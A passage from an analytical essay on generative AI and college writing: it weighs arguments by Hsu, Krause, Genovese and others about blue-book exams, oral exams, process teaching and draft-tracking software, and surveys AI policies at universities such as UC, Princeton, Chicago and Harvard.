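The rest of Potter's case is stronger, and Fischman and Gardner offer some support for it. More than three quarters of the faculty and administrators they interviewed took the transformational view of college. But when the two researchers went on campus tours, they heard far more about clubs and dining than about academic subjects. One trustee advised new students to avoid professors known for failing people. Students who hear all this and are then handed a rubric might understandably doubt the talk of transformation.

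Potter's objection supports the third step of Hsu's argument. Hsu puts much of the blame on testing before college, and Potter adds that colleges carry on in the same way. But her objection weakens his claim about what the humanities stand to lose, because if most papers were already written for the grade, AI is destroying less humanistic learning than his essay suggests.

Krause thinks professors blame AI for too much. In *Sad Professors*, he lists older reasons for their despair, including smartphones, social media, the pandemic, climate change and the soaring cost of college. Falling enrollment has changed his own job far more than AI has.

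Krause also thinks that universities have long treated required courses as unimportant. His own, in the 1980s, were mostly large lectures, and graduate students or part-timers usually taught the smaller ones. Courses that seemed a waste of time at least didn't cost him much, whereas today's students may go into debt for them. He reports that at least 90% of the AI cheating he has penalized was in first-year composition, a required course, rather than in more advanced ones. He can only count the students he caught, and older students may be better at hiding it. But his experience matches what the Bard students said about boredom, and he admits that he would be tempted to use AI if he had to pass pre-calculus today.

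Hsu could accept nearly all of this. He writes that none of the proposed fixes "could turn back the preconditions of American youth," so he doesn't think the trouble began with ChatGPT either. If Krause is right, taking chatbots away would make students do the work again without making them interested in it.

### When there is no magic

Hsu thinks students lose something by skipping courses they dislike, mainly because they might discover something by accident. But he admits that much of the college work he hadn't wanted to do "didn't really yield magic," and this weakens his argument more than these objections do. If most required papers lead to no such discovery, the nursing student who has AI write her *Macbeth* paper has probably lost little, and may spend the evening on something she cares about.

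Hsu can reply that he never said such discoveries were common, only that they happen and can't be planned. But that argument would justify requiring almost any subject, since an idea from any of them might stay with a student. He needs to show that difficult work in the humanities is more likely to change students than whatever they would do instead, and he offers no evidence for this.

On Fischman and Gardner's scale of 1 to 3, graduating students scored higher on average than incoming ones, so college may do some good. But alumni five to ten years out scored about the same as new graduates, which gives no sign of ideas blossoming later. Such a score could easily miss a nurse remembering a line of *Macbeth* on a night shift, so the alumni result is only weak evidence against Hsu.

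Even if the chance is small, students who hand over to AI every paper they expect to dislike are relying on their guesses at 18 about what will interest them. Some of those guesses will be wrong, and the students will have no way to find out which.

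## Whether college writing can survive

Colleges have to get students to do the work again if students are to find out which of their guesses were wrong. People who want to save college writing may have different things in mind. Some want to keep the take-home essay, a paper that students write outside class, unsupervised, over days or weeks. Others care about sustained writing, the practice of staying with one argument long enough to find out what is wrong with it. Others want to preserve the belief that college should form a person. A college can keep one of these and lose another. If it assigns a *Hamlet* paper and every student has Claude write it, the take-home essay survives but nobody practices sustained writing. If it replaces the paper with long conversations about the play, the essay is gone but the belief may survive.

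Hsu doesn't predict which of these will last. He told WNYC that there was "no single answer", short of magically rethinking what education is. In the essay he lists eliminating core requirements, rethinking grades and teaching skepticism about AI, but doubts that any of them could undo "the preconditions of American youth." In a passage that Public Seminar quotes, he adds that professors can redesign their classes, "but there is only so much we control." His doubt is mostly about the belief, because a professor can replace an assignment in a week but can't undo the dozen years of testing that students went through before college.

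### Exams on paper and aloud

Siva Vaidhyanathan, a media scholar who was returning to blue books, told Hsu, "Maybe we go all the way back to 450 B.C." He presumably meant the Athens of Socrates, where students had to think in front of their teacher. Blue-book exams let teachers know who wrote each answer and require students to know the material.

In a blue-book exam, the student loses the chance to change her mind. Suppose the student who thinks Hamlet is a coward remembers Polonius with ten minutes left. At home she would start again with a better claim, but in the exam she will probably squeeze in a sentence about him or leave him out.

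In *The Cures for AI Are Killing Us*, Michael Genovese (2026) argues that this loss will damage the humanities. He imagines a committee choosing graduate students in English in 2030. The applicants wrote their own samples, but all of them lose coherence after two or three pages, because the applicants' professors had tried to keep AI out of their courses by assigning short handwritten pieces, journals and personal responses. Genovese adds that these assignments don't even keep AI out, since he has received personal reflections that a chatbot wrote.

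A student's account in The Point's *Edu Ex Machina* describes something similar to his imaginary committee. In one semester, a history course known for teaching writing replaced its final paper with a supervised exam, a religion course shortened its assignments, and a course on the history of AI gave quizzes instead of essays. The student never had to develop a thought for longer than a couple of hours, felt the arguments getting "shallower", and learned that serious lapses in reasoning would go unpunished. This is one person's impression, but the student noticed the decline without using AI to write the work.

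Genovese's prediction depends on exams replacing long papers, but a department can use both. A reader of Dan Sarofian-Butin's *Return of handwritten essays is a hopeless response to ChatGPT* (2025) commented that exams had always made up about half the marks in his own department's degrees, and semester-long dissertations most of the rest. That combination keeps sustained writing, but a dissertation is a long take-home essay, so the department still has to worry about who wrote it.

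Sarofian-Butin, a professor of education at Merrimack College, objects to blue books partly because they disadvantage some students. He estimates that 10% of students have a learning disability and that anxiety seriously impairs the performance of 10% to 35% in timed exams. Another reader proposed having students type on computers without internet access. This would help students who struggle with handwriting, but it wouldn't help those who think well but slowly, and extra time helps them only up to a point. Sarofian-Butin also thinks blue books belong to an outdated model in which professors transmit knowledge and students reproduce it. This objection is less convincing, because an exam question can ask for an argument as easily as for facts.

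Unlike a blue book exam, an oral exam has the advantage that a professor can combine it with a take-home essay, as Joe Cruz did at Williams. If the *Hamlet* student has forgotten Polonius, the professor can bring him up and see how she responds. But 45-minute exams for a lecture class of 70 would take more than 52 hours, not including grading. Oral exams also disadvantage some students. McKenzie wonders how Cruz's method would suit one of her students, who grew up in a culture where women may not speak to men outside their families, or another who had suffered a concussion and might struggle to recall an earlier class on the spot.

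### Following the drafts

Process teaching means teaching writing through drafts, feedback and revision. Dan Melzer recommended it to Hsu, and Krause says that nearly everyone in his field has recommended it for 50 years. Of the remedies, it best protects sustained writing, because the teacher sees and discusses changes of mind like the *Hamlet* student's. It also takes a lot of time, because someone has to read all the drafts, and Krause's classes have about 25 students.

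Process teaching used to discourage cheating too. In *Sad Professors*, Krause argues that faking a series of drafts takes more work than writing the paper. That was a good argument when students had to fake them by hand, but a chatbot will produce a clumsy first draft and an improved second one on request. Krause now finds two or three cases of AI cheating in each section of composition. He has started using software to check for it, a "trust but verify" attitude he calls "kind of sad".

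In *How to Save the Take-Home Essay by Making the Writing Process Visible*, Chris Gortmaker (2026) is more optimistic about software. He uses Process Feedback, a free browser extension that analyzes how a student drafted and revised a paper in Google Docs. For two years he has kept assigning take-home essays, both in small seminars and in a lecture course of 70 students. He prefers the extension to AI detectors, which give a score but reveal little about how the student wrote. With the *Hamlet* paper, he could see the claim about cowardice appear, stay for a page and then disappear. Gortmaker could also see if Alex had pasted in a finished paper from Claude, and talk to him about it.

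Sarofian-Butin dismisses process-tracking software as another detection tool that students will learn to evade. He has a point, since a patient cheat can retype an AI essay with pauses and deletions, and a program could probably do it for him. A more serious problem is that a student may get her claim from a chatbot in another window and then write it up herself, sentence by sentence. The software's record will look convincing because she did put the idea into words, but it can't show that the idea came from the chatbot.

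Gortmaker's method still makes the laziest kind of cheating harder, and it takes far less time than giving 70 people oral exams. But it changes the take-home essay, because a teacher now checks afterward how students wrote at home. Gortmaker says this doesn't have to be policing. That probably depends on whether students see his questions as interest in their writing or as an investigation.

### Changing what students have to gain

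The other remedies on Hsu's list are meant to make students less inclined to cheat. Teaching skepticism about AI takes few resources, but it would hardly have changed Alex's behavior, because he knew that he was cheating and that he had retained very little.

Rethinking grades gets closer to why students use AI to write their papers. Meghan O'Rourke, the Yale writing teacher, observes that students who might once have settled for a "gentleman's C" can now use AI to get "the technocrat's A". If a college stopped giving As for papers, students would have less reason to generate them, and the college could keep the take-home essay. But scholarships and graduate schools rely on grades, and some students wouldn't do the reading without them. The AI history course in The Point removed the temptation to fake an essay by dropping the essay and grading partly on attendance.

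Hsu had heard quite a few people suggest dropping core requirements, so that someone like Alex would never have to take art history. Professors could then assign papers to students who had chosen to be there. Krause's experience and the Bard interviews suggest that such students would use AI less. Hsu considers the proposal somewhat extreme and fears it would make college vocational "in a more aggressive way than it already is now."

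He may overestimate how many students would choose only practical courses. More than a third of the students Fischman and Gardner interviewed wanted to explore new subjects, and many of them would presumably still sign up for art history. But Hsu most wants to reach the students who wouldn't sign up, and they would lose the chance to discover something by accident. This remedy protects the honesty of take-home essays better than the others do, but it also does the least to support the belief that college should shape students even when they haven't asked for it.

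### What colleges have chosen

Nobody seems to have counted how many courses have changed their assignments. The available figures are indirect, such as the 80% rise in blue-book sales that Sarofian-Butin reports at a University of California student store. The rise shows that professors there want more handwritten work, but not whether they have dropped any papers to make room for it.

Colleges have continued the turn toward partnerships with AI companies that Hsu noticed in 2025. In December 2025, USC (2025) announced that all its students and staff would get ChatGPT Edu, a version for universities. The ten-campus University of California announced a $1.2 million-a-year agreement with OpenAI on November 19, 2026, according to the Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that faculty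 members called the deal "unwise". The College Fix's *UC will pay $1.2M a year to give students access to ChatGPT* (2026) describes their fear that it would look like an "endorsement" of AI in every course.

At Princeton, some of the resistance came from students. In October 2025, a student writing in The Daily Princetonian (2025) had asked the university to provide ChatGPT Plus because not everyone could spend $20 a month on it. In September 2026, Princeton's president, Christopher Eisgruber, warned against relying too much on AI in his speech at the start of the academic year, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Eisgruber encourages critical thinking, independence from AI at Opening Exercises* (2026). The following month, the university announced free ChatGPT subscriptions for everyone. John Warner (2026), in *What (if Anything) Do We Value About Teaching Writing?*, describes many students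 objecting in the student paper that they wanted to learn. Students who write to a newspaper may not be typical, but their objections are hard to reconcile with the idea that students simply want the easiest route to an A.

The University of Chicago has both restricted AI and bought access to it. The Korea Times' *Good call, University of Chicago* (2026), an editorial from the Chicago Tribune, praises a policy under which students in the core social science courses generally read, write and analyze without AI. The policy also bars their professors from using it to write course materials. The College Fix's *UChicago gives staff, students access to Claude for research, education* describes the university's plan to give Claude to its staff and later its students. The Chicago Maroon's opinion piece *Welcoming Claude into the Classroom Risks the Soul of Education* calls this buying everyone "a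 supercharged cheating machine". The two policies are consistent if students should learn to think without AI before they use it. The study of patent lawyers gives that order some support, because drafting with AI helped only the senior lawyers write better later without it. But students who have free access to Claude for one course can also use it to do their homework for another.

Chicago has also put more into teaching writing. Palmer (2026) reports in *New in AI* that it launched a Chicago Center for Writing in late October 2026, and that all first-year students will have to take an AI-free writing course there from fall 2027. The course is a form of process teaching, in which students revise their arguments and criticize one another's drafts. UChicago News' *Ushering in a new era for writing education at UChicago* explains that the course replaces a requirement whose classes met only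 three times a quarter, and that about 20% of first-year students were taking the new course in 2025–26. One of them recalled that classmates' comments had exposed assumptions she hadn't thought through, as Polonius does for the *Hamlet* student.

Colleges can evidently agree with Hsu about writing and still disagree about what to do in class. Arizona State University also holds that writing is thinking, but it is building generative AI into most of its writing courses, according to ASU News' *ASU launches ‘AI-Informed Writing Classroom’* (2026). Elon University wants its students to learn to use AI too, but every first-year writing class there includes time without technology, according to the university's *Writing and Generative AI*.

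What happened at Harvard is less clear. McKenzie writes that the university closed its Writing Center, but Harvard Magazine's *Harvard College Shutters Dudley Community, Lays Off Writing Center Director* reports that in late July 2026 the university laid off Jane Rosenzweig, the center's director for 22 years, and merged the center with other offices. A spokesperson said all the tutors could stay and students could still see them. More than 100 people signed a letter calling the decision "reckless". The dean of undergraduate education, Amanda Claybaugh, replied that she shared their conviction that "the teaching of writing is the teaching of thinking".

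The layoff was part of a restructuring that eliminated 36 positions, so it isn't evidence that Harvard thinks AI has made writing unnecessary. A college can value writing and still cut its spending on it. Even so, Harvard's tutors lost the person who trained them and wrote the AI lessons for its first-year writing courses. Elsewhere, the University of Iowa closed its Magid Center for Writing in January 2026 and moved the certificates to its journalism school, and Loyola University Chicago cut its writing center's services to save money.

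### Progress and despair

Warner, a columnist who writes about teaching writing, reported in November 2026 that schools and colleges had made "significant progress" on how to teach writing now that students have AI. He finds that in the most successful ones, students, teachers and administrators work on the problem together. He bases this on well over a hundred talks, workshops and interviews over nearly four years. That experience is broad but may not be representative, because people who invite a speaker on teaching writing have already decided to do something about the problem.

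In May 2026, The New Yorker published a much gloomier account, Jay Caspian Kang's "The Despair of the Professor in the Age of A.I." According to Krause, it presents reflections from about a dozen teachers. One, J.S. Peters, choked up while introducing assignments she had redesigned to keep AI out. She told her students that earlier classes had struggled to reach their own ideas and had succeeded, and that this no longer happened. Krause is sure that most of those earlier students embraced the struggle, but also that some cheated.

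Neither account measures what students learn, and both could be right. Colleges may have become much better at designing assignments while many students still avoid the hard parts. Warner is also optimistic partly because he thinks everyone's interests are aligned, since students want to learn and teachers want them to. The Princeton protests suggest that many students do want to learn, but a student who wants to learn can still want to get a particular paper over with.

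Warner is more worried about high schools, where he thinks accountability rules prevent teachers from adapting. When he shows teachers an approach that he believes gets students to focus on learning, they tell him they would love to use it, "but …" Hsu thinks students learn to work for grades during these years. By the time a first-year writing teacher in college can ask them to work differently, they have had a lot of practice working for grades.
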